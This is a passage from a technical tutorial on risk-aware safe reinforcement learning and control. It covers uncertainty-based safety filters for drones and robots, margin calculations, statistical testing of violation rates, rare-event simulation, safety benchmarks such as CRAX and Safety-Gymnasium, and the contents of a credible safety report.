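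Checking a whole contour takes too much computation for many robots, so Fisac and colleagues check only the current state in their experiments. Suppose the range is a 95% interval and new data shift the estimated force by one standard deviation without changing the uncertainty. The probability that the true force lies in the range then falls to 83%, or to 48% after a shift of two standard deviations. With a threshold of 80%, the safe controller would take over after a shift of about 1.1 standard deviations.

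They tested this on small four-rotor drones. One had to follow a path between the floor and a 2.8 m ceiling. Its model allowed for forces equivalent to an acceleration of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction, and the drone recalculated this range in flight. The first recalculation used only ten seconds of data and gave a safe set that was too large. The drone then measured forces close to the edge of the range, and the safe controller repeatedly kept it away from the floor until a better model was ready.

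In another test, they turned on a fan that the model didn't include. With the check, the drone avoided the disturbed air near the floor. Without it, the drone hit the floor several times, even though the safe controller was still active at the boundary. These tests are demonstrations and don't establish a failure rate, and checking a single state gives only a local guarantee. But no risk measure on the original model would have covered an omitted influence like the fan.

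*SEVI*, introduced earlier, rejects an action if either its predicted risk or the uncertainty of that prediction is too high. It needs no equations describing the robot. A neural network estimates the risk of a future violation from camera images, the robot's state and the proposed action. The network also outputs numbers that represent how much evidence supports the estimate, so a single pass gives both the risk and its uncertainty. This is faster than an ensemble, which would need several passes. SEVI replaces rejected actions with those of a recovery policy, which learns from human demonstrations of how to retreat from dangerous situations.

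The table compares the number of unsafe events during training for three triggers. All of them used the same recovery policy.

| Task | Predicted risk from an ordinary network | Predicted risk from SEVI's network | Predicted risk or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the middle block of a stack (simulated) | 220 | 234 | 154 |
| Placing a nut on a peg (simulated) | 358 | 360 | 310 |
| Inserting a USB connector (real robot) | 35 | 32 | 15 |

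SEVI's risk estimate alone was no better than the ordinary network's, so the improvement came from the uncertainty check. On the USB task, adding the check also raised the final success rate from 66% to 83%. The check might help simply by triggering more interventions, and ruling this out would require a comparison at equal intervention rates.

SEVI has no formal guarantee, and its uncertainty check misses many failures in unfamiliar conditions. When the researchers added distracting objects and rearranged the cable, SEVI detected only 57% of unsafe USB trajectories, compared with 43% for an ensemble.

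### Margins that cover more than one risk

A simpler way to combine risks is to tighten the limit on a state by a margin that depends on all of them. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, do this for a drone that learns to copy an expert. They start from the predicted next position and consider every distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of it. They then require that the CVaR of the amount by which the drone crosses a boundary is at most zero. For n straight boundaries and a permitted risk δ, the margin is

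ρ·√(n/δ)

With ρ = 2 cm and two boundaries, the drone has to aim 12.6 cm inside the limits at a risk of 5%, and 28.3 cm inside them at a risk of 1%.

The square root appears because a distribution can stay close to the prediction on average while putting a little probability far away. With one boundary, the worst case puts 5% of the probability 8.9 cm beyond the prediction and leaves the rest where it was, which gives a root-mean-square distance of 2 cm. This set is useful against omitted effects because it is defined by distance. The nominal prediction is a single point, so a limit on relative entropy would allow no other outcome, whereas a Wasserstein ball includes every nearby one.

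In Aboudonia and Hovakimyan's simulation, the expert flies a circle of radius 0.8 m that touches two boundaries. A fast adaptive controller estimates disturbances and cancels what it can, and the learned policy has to allow for the rest. Policies without the safety term crossed the boundaries, while the policy with it followed the circle but moved inwards near the boundaries. The study doesn't report violation rates or test the safety term without the Wasserstein ball, so the ball's contribution is unclear. The safety term is a penalty during training, not a strict constraint, and the researchers chose ρ by experiment.

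*Risk-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Control of Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) uses a margin to decide how far to override a learned policy. It computes a safe set and a safe controller from recorded data, then applies the mixture

u = φ·(safe action) + (1 − φ)·(learned action)

with the smallest φ that keeps the next state in the safe set with the required probability. Suppose the tank's learned policy would bring the average next level to 0.30 m above the target, and the safe controller would bring it to the target. With noise of 0.1 m and a permitted risk of 1%, the average has to be at least 0.233 m below the limit of 0.4 m, or at most 0.167 m above the target. The smallest sufficient φ is 0.44.

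The method builds the safe controller from a weighted combination of recorded steps, and large weights amplify the noise in the record. It therefore searches for weights that give a large safe set while limiting the spread of the next state. It can work with less varied data than fitting a full model requires, but less variety also limits which controllers it can produce. For example, if every command in the tank's log was half the level, any combination of the recorded steps gives a gain of 0.5.

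The paper also gives a margin of √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations for a permitted risk ε, again from Cantelli's inequality. This is very cautious for normal noise. At 1% risk it requires 9.9 standard deviations instead of 2.3. In the tank that is almost a metre, and no value of φ would be enough. But a margin based on an underestimated variance is too small. If the tank's noise is 0.15 m instead of 0.1 m, the margin of 0.233 m gives a risk of 6% instead of the intended 1%.

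### An order of design

These combinations suggest an order in which to make the decisions:

1. **Write the specification.** For the tank, the level must stay within 0.4 m of the target, with a probability of at least 99.9% at each step.
2. **Choose the uncertainty set.** List the errors that could break the specification, including those outside the nominal model, such as a slow valve or a biased sensor.
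3. **Build the safety filter.** It has to meet the specification for every model in the set, and needs a fallback for when the real system leaves the set.
4. **Choose a risk measure for what remains.** Among the policies that work with the filter, pick the one with the best balance of average return and spread.

Each decision depends on the ones before it. The specification determines which errors matter. For example, a small error in the pump's electricity use affects the cost but can't make the tank overflow, so the filter's uncertainty set doesn't need to include it. The filter comes after the uncertainty set because a filter is only as reliable as its model, as in the example of the car with weak brakes.

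The risk measure comes last because the filter changes the returns. If the fallback shuts down production in 2% of runs, those runs may make up most of the bad tail. A policy that looked steady without the filter may then have a poor CVaR with it. Starting with the risk measure can also hide a categorical risk, as in the feed tank, where the return was perfect even when the tank overflowed.

The engineer will usually have to go through the list more than once. A new policy may visit states where the model has little data, and the uncertainty set must then be wider and the filter stricter.

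### When the margins leave no action

Margins that are each reasonable can add up to a requirement that is impossible to meet. Suppose the tank's valve responds at once, but the sensor may be wrong by 0.05 m and the model's prediction by another 0.05 m. For a permitted risk of 0.1% per step, normally distributed noise needs a margin of 3.09 standard deviations, or 0.309 m. The total is 0.409 m, which exceeds the 0.4 m limit, so even aiming exactly for the target isn't certified as safe.

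The table shows how much room several changes would leave around the target.

| Change | Room on either side of the target |
|---|---|
| None | −0.009 m |
| Calibrate the sensor to within 0.02 m | 0.021 m |
| Steady the inflow, so that the noise is 0.08 m | 0.053 m |
| Permit a risk of 1% per step | 0.067 m |
| Treat sensor and model errors as random and independent | 0.072 m |

The first thing to look for is double-counted caution. Adding the three margins assumes that the sensor and the model are both at their worst, in the same direction, during a rare disturbance. If the sensor and model errors are random and independent, with a standard deviation of 0.025 m each, the combined standard deviation, including the disturbance, is only 0.106 m. Combining the errors this way leaves the most room without reducing safety, but only if the assumption is true. It fails if the sensor has a constant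 bias, which adds to the other errors every time.

The next step is to reduce the uncertainty. Calibrating a sensor costs little compared with accepting more overflows. If a shield has wide intervals, the engineer can collect more samples of the transitions that use most of the budget. The engineer should compare how much room each measure gains with what it costs, because the largest margin isn't always the cheapest to reduce.

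If that isn't enough, the engineer should relax requirements that express preferences before those that protect safety. Requiring the CVaR of the return to stay above a threshold can rule out every action. Using CVaR only to rank the safe actions avoids this problem. A filter may also be tuned more strictly than the specification requires, for example if its planning horizon is too short.

Narrowing the uncertainty set is riskier and needs evidence. Fisac and colleagues warn that a confidence level close to 1 may produce a "small or even empty safe set". Their approach allows a lower level because the online check can catch some errors outside the narrower set. A narrow set is still a poor choice if the machine can fail within a step or two, because the check has to act before the failure.

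The specification should be the last thing to change, and whoever is responsible for the consequences should make that decision. With one-minute steps, permitting a risk of 1% instead of 0.1% allows the level to be outside its limits for 14 minutes a day instead of a minute and a half. A penalty can relax the specification without anyone noticing. When no action meets the limit, a program with a strict constraint reports that it has no solution, whereas a program with a penalty returns the violation with the smallest penalty. Engineers who use a penalty to keep the machine running should log every violation and the margin that caused it. If nobody will accept any of these changes, the machine itself has to change, for instance by fitting a taller tank.

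## Testing whether each risk has been controlled

To test a learned controller, an engineer freezes the policy, writes down the requirement, and collects runs that were not used for training or tuning. The controller passes if even the unfavourable end of a confidence interval meets the requirement. The number of runs needed depends on the kind of risk, and for structural risk no number of runs in a single simulator is enough.

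### Spread

The usual confidence interval for variance assumes normally distributed returns. If 100 runs have a standard deviation of 10, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is 8.8 to 11.6. For lopsided returns, the interval can be much too narrow. In the earlier gamble, which returns 12 in 95% of runs and −20 in the rest, the estimated variance depends on how many failures happen to occur, so it fluctuates almost three times as much as it would if returns were normally distributed.

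The *bootstrap* doesn't assume a normal distribution. A program draws a new set of returns at random from the recorded ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the variance. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. But the bootstrap can't account for failures missing from the record. Twenty runs of the gamble have a 36% chance of containing no failures, in which case both ends of the interval are zero.

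CVaR is harder to estimate because the worst 1% of 1,000 runs is only ten runs. The other 990 only help establish where the tail begins. Even if returns are normal, the standard error of this CVaR is about 4.6 times that of the mean, so equal precision would take about 21 times as many runs.

The estimation error can be much larger for other distributions. Suppose a controller has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing on each run, and returns −900 if it crashes and 100 otherwise. Crashes make up a tenth of the worst 1% of runs, so the true CVaR is 0. But a sample of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing no crashes, in which case the estimate is 100. Each crash in the sample lowers the estimate by 100.

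A guaranteed interval needs an assumption about the tail, such as a lowest possible return. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality for estimating averages when such limits are known, and the inequality can also bound CVaR. With 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, the true share of runs below any given return is within 4.3 percentage points of the observed share. For CVaR over the worst 1% of runs, that margin is wider than the tail itself, so every run in the tail could still have the lowest possible return. The lower limit on CVaR rises above that return only after about 18,400 runs.

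*Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2019) derives CVaR bounds that are usually tighter than the previous best. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) handles heavy-tailed returns by truncating extreme samples, and assumes that the average of some power of the return is bounded.

### Unsafe events

If a controller violates its specification in a fraction p of runs, the probability that n independent runs contain no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence, this has to be at most 5%:

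n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For p = 10⁻⁴, the test requires 29,956 runs without a violation. A controller with a violation rate of 10⁻⁴ or more would then pass at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that the tested controller has a 95% probability of being safe.

Many controllers that meet the requirement will fail this test. A controller with half the permitted violation rate passes only 22% of the time, and to have a 90% chance of passing, its rate must be about 28 times lower than the limit. A longer test can allow some violations. One violation in about 47,400 runs supports the same claim, as do two in about 63,000.

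The engineer has to choose the number of test runs in advance. If the engineer plans 30,000 runs but extends the test to 47,400 when exactly one violation occurs, a controller with a violation rate of 10⁻⁴ passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Retuning the controller and repeating the test after each failure raises the chance of a false pass further. If ten successive versions are all just over the limit, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them passes.

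The runs also have to be independent, and each has to last as long as the horizon in the claim. A thousand consecutive steps from one tank don't count as a thousand runs, because a high level tends to persist from one step to the next.

The same rule gives a better lower limit for CVaR. After 1,000 runs, the engineer can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of runs return less than the lowest return recorded. If none of the 1,000 runs in the crash example crashed, at most three-tenths of the worst 1% of runs can return as little as −900, and the rest return at least 100. The CVaR is therefore at least −200, with the same 95% confidence.

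Some requirements are far too strict for such tests to verify. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) cites failure rates below 10⁻⁹ for critical subsystems. Showing that a subsystem meets this requirement would take three billion runs without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine if each run lasted an hour.

### Statistical model checking

*Statistical model checking* applies the same reasoning to logical specifications. A program simulates a probabilistic model many times, checks each run against a formula, and calculates an interval for the probability that the formula holds.

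Budde and colleagues recommend the *Clopper–Pearson interval* for estimating probabilities. The upper end of the 95% interval is the violation rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing as few violations as were observed, or fewer. The lower end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing as many, or more. After three violations in 1,000 runs, the interval is 0.06% to 0.87%. The textbook normal interval is −0.04% to 0.64%, and it has zero width if there are no violations. Estimating any probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes at most 9,701 runs with the Clopper–Pearson interval, compared with 18,445 using an older bound found in several tools.

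Some tools do not achieve their stated confidence level. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of existing tools and found that only two of the ten that let users choose the precision had a sound method for probabilities. A common mistake is to recalculate the interval after every run and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. Intervals for average rewards can be even less reliable. In a system where a one-in-a-thousand outcome dominated the average, a textbook 95% interval from 500 runs contained the true value only about 39% of the time, which matches the chance that the outcome occurs at all in 500 runs.

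The *sequential probability ratio test* allows early stopping without this mistake. The engineer chooses an acceptable rate and an unacceptable one, say 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, and the program tracks how much more likely the results are under one rate than the other. With a 5% risk of error either way, the controller passes after about 32,700 runs without a violation. One violation adds about 25,600 runs to that number, and the controller fails if two occur within the first 18,400. If the true rate lies between the two chosen rates, there is no guarantee about the verdict.

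### Rare-event simulation

When failures are rare, almost all ordinary simulation runs contain none. *Importance sampling*, the reweighting used earlier for simulated storms, avoids this. In the tank with k = 1 and no delay, the level at each step is the last disturbance, w, and the probability that it exceeds +0.4 m is about 0.00003. The engineer can draw disturbances with a mean of 0.4 m, so that half of them exceed the limit. Each sample above the limit counts as e^(8 − 40w) failures, the ratio of its true probability density to the simulated one. At the limit this is about 0.0003. A thousand samples then give a standard error of about 7% of the estimated probability, whereas ordinary simulation would need about seven million for the same precision.

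*Splitting* keeps the original probabilities. The program sets a series of levels on the way to failure, copies the runs that reach each level, and continues the copies from there. If a tenth of runs get from each level to the next, five levels correspond to a failure probability of 10⁻⁵. Under ideal conditions, 1,000 runs per level would estimate this to within roughly 20%.

Both methods can give a precise but wrong answer. If the engineer only makes high inflows more common, the simulation may never include a failure that starts with a sticking valve. The answer also depends on the extreme tail of the disturbance distribution, where engineers rarely have data. In the first tank example, noise of 0.11 m instead of 0.1 m made violations more than four times as likely.

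### Guarantees from scenarios

An engineer often uses the same runs to fit something, such as a safe region, and to judge it. The *scenario approach* allows for this. Suppose the engineer takes the largest deviation in 1,000 runs as the width of a tube. Only one number has been fitted, so the zero-failure rule still applies, and at most 0.3% of new runs should exceed the width, with 95% confidence. For d fitted parameters, N runs and a confidence of 1 − δ, the limit ε on the violation rate is the solution of

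Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. With d = 1 the left side is (1 − ε)ᴺ, the zero-failure rule again. With ten parameters and 1,000 runs, ε rises to about 1.6%, because a more flexible fit can adapt to chance features of the sample.

The fitting problem has to be *convex*, roughly meaning that a mixture of two permitted settings is also permitted. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) meets this condition by building its barrier function as a weighted sum of fixed features. It then uses a finite sample of disturbances to bound the function's change over one step for every state at once. A neural-network barrier generally wouldn't meet the convexity condition.

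In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) use scenarios to improve a policy as well as to test it. They trained policies to control a simulated four-legged "ant" and to balance a pole on a cart, using camera images. They used 1,000 runs to fit a strict and a lenient boundary around the states that seemed safe, then continued training from starting states likely to lead into the zone between the two boundaries.

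| Task | Range for the violation probability, before | After ordinary further training | After their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.11–0.41 | 0.20–0.45 | 0.09–0.18 |
| Pole on a cart | 0.21–0.48 | 0.21–0.43 | 0.10–0.15 |

The ranges are much narrower, but even the better one allows violations in 15% of runs. The figures may also be too low, because Prashant and Easwaran calculate them with a simplified formula. For one parameter and no violations, the formula gives a risk of zero however few runs there are, which contradicts the theorem it comes from.

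They also assume that runs sampled in training represent those in deployment, and call this assumption trivial. The National Academies report, by contrast, warns that such guarantees "make assumptions that are violated in practice".

### Testing and proof

A formal proof covers every behaviour of a model, including those too rare to appear in any test. For example, if disturbances never exceed 0.3 m and the valve responds at once, the tank with k = 1 can never be more than 0.3 m from its target, because its deviation from the target always equals the last disturbance. The proof assumes that the model and the specification are right and that the software does what the equations describe, and its conclusion is false if the valve responds late.

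Testing the real tank requires no model, but the result holds only if the test runs are independent and resemble those in later use.

Tests and proofs work well together, because tests can check a proof's assumptions. If a proof assumes that no disturbance exceeds 0.3 m, and 30,000 independent measurements include none above that limit, the engineer can be 95% confident that larger disturbances occur in fewer than one step in 10,000. The proof covers all the other steps, but the overall guarantee can't be stronger than this figure.

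### Structural error

More runs in the same simulator reduce the sampling error but leave the simulator's errors unchanged. For example, if the tank with k = 0.5 and a slow valve is tested in a simulator that leaves out the delay, a million independent samples give a 95% interval of 0.00049 to 0.00058 for the probability of being outside the limits. The true probability is about 0.01, and more samples would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

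*Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) bounds CVaR when the samples come from a different distribution, provided the difference between the distributions is limited. When the samples come from a simulator, that limit has to be very tight. If the real and simulated probabilities of falling below some return can differ by half a percentage point, half of the worst 1% of real runs could be outcomes the simulator never produces.

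#### Changing the conditions

Stress tests deliberately change the simulator. For a robot, they might increase the payload, delay a command, bias a sensor or strengthen gusts. The table shows changes of this kind for the tank and the probability of being outside the limits at a given step.

| Change | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00053 | 0.000063 |
| Valve 20% weaker | 0.0014 | 0.000089 |
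| Sensor reads 0.05 m too high | 0.0013 | 0.00024 |
| Disturbances 50% stronger | 0.021 | 0.0077 |
| Valve responds one step late | 0.0098 | unstable |

The controller with k = 1 performs best in every row except the last, so an engineer who picked the controller that performs best in the most rows would pick the one that can fail completely.

Changes can also interact. With k = 0.5, a valve twice as strong as expected reduces violations and a one-step delay is tolerable, but together they make the tank unstable. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten quantities with three values each have 59,049 combinations.

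An optimiser can instead search for dangerous combinations of conditions, for example by minimising the robustness score. If these combinations make up 0.1% of the range, 1,000 random tests have a 37% chance of missing them all, whereas a search can follow falling scores towards them. But a search doesn't show how often a failure would occur, and it may find nothing only because it tested the wrong conditions.

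#### Trials on hardware

Hardware can reveal errors that nobody thought to put in the simulator. The engineer can introduce it in stages, so that early mistakes do little harm:

1. Connect the real valve and control computer to a simulated tank. Timing the valve's response to one sudden command would reveal the delay that a million simulated runs missed.
2. Let the old controller run the real tank while the new one only records the commands it would have sent. This tests the sensors and software, but not the feedback, because the new commands have no effect.
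3. Let the new controller run the tank with water, narrower limits and an independent shut-off.
4. Move to the normal liquid under supervision, then gradually allow the full range of conditions.

At each stage, the engineer should compare the measured levels with the simulator's predictions and investigate any pattern in the errors before continuing. Hardware trials are usually too few to establish a low failure rate by themselves, so their main use is to check whether the simulator's low estimates of that rate can be trusted.

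### What current benchmarks measure

The best-known benchmarks each concentrate on one or two kinds of risk.

| Benchmark | What it mainly measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (2023) | Categorical risk, as the average total cost per run | The share of runs with a violation, bad tails and model error |
| CRAX (2026) | The same, in a much faster simulator | The same |
| safe-control-gym (2022) | Constraint violations, including under disturbances and changed physical properties | Larger robots, since its systems are a cart-pole and simple drones |
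| Robust Gymnasium (2025) | Structural risk, as the loss of performance under disruption | Errors that the tester didn't include, and usually the probability of a violation |

Safety-Gymnasium assigns costs to events such as touching or moving a hazard, leaving a safe region and exceeding a speed limit (*SB-TRPO*, 2025). *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the benchmark is built around limits on the expected total cost.

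In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) offer a successor with eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They trained each method for 500 million steps with ten random seeds and tested the final policies over 128 episodes. They counted a policy as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. The table summarises six of the eight methods over all 24 combinations of task and level.

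| Method | Safe | Highest reward among safe methods |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, which ignores cost | 12% | 2 |
| PPO with cost subtracted from reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 96% | 2 |
| CRPO | 58% | 3 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 |
| P3O | 71% | 8 |

No method was best on both measures, and the ranking depends on tuning. On a task where a robot pushes a block, changing one general training setting raised the reward of three methods from 25–34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS.

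Tomilin and colleagues also measured how many training runs a fair comparison needs. The 95% interval for a method's score was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five, and narrowed slowly after that. These intervals describe differences between training runs, so they don't measure statistical risk.

The 128 episodes are also too few to assess rare events. Even with no violations, they would only show that a policy's violation rate was below 2.3%. Simulation is now fast enough to run many more. At the roughly one million steps per second that CRAX reaches on some tasks, 30,000 episodes of 1,000 steps would take about half a minute.

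*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers more than sixty tasks in which a tester can disrupt the observations, the actions or the environment. The disruption can be present during training or only in the final test, and a test-only disruption is closer to an unmodelled error. In a running task, PPO's performance fell faster when the noise appeared only in the test. In another, false observations chosen by a language model did more damage than random noise from the same range. The paper reports these results as graphs, without a summary score to compare with those from CRAX.

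### What a safety report should state

A reader can judge a safety claim only if the report gives:

- the specification, its time horizon, and whether the probability is per step or per run
- the number of independent runs, the number of violations, and any runs left out
- the confidence level, the method behind the interval, and the rule for ending the test
- how many controllers the team trained and how it chose the one it tested
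- the average return and its bad tail, with intervals
- whether a safety filter was active, and how often it intervened
- whether the runs took place in a simulator or on hardware, and under what conditions
- which changes the team tried, alone and together, and the worst result
- the conditions under which the claim no longer holds.

Suppose a company claims that its warehouse robot is "99.99% safe" because it completed a million simulated steps without a collision. The steps came from 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps each, so the zero-failure rule only supports 99.7% per run. Showing 99.99% per run would take about 30 times as many runs. If the company meant 99.99% per step, a robot with that rate would collide in almost 10% of runs, assuming the steps are independent.

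If the team also used these runs to pick the best of 20 policies, the supported figure falls to 99.4%, because each policy could have done well by luck. If the simulated robot never carried a load, the test provides no evidence about how the real one stops with a full load.
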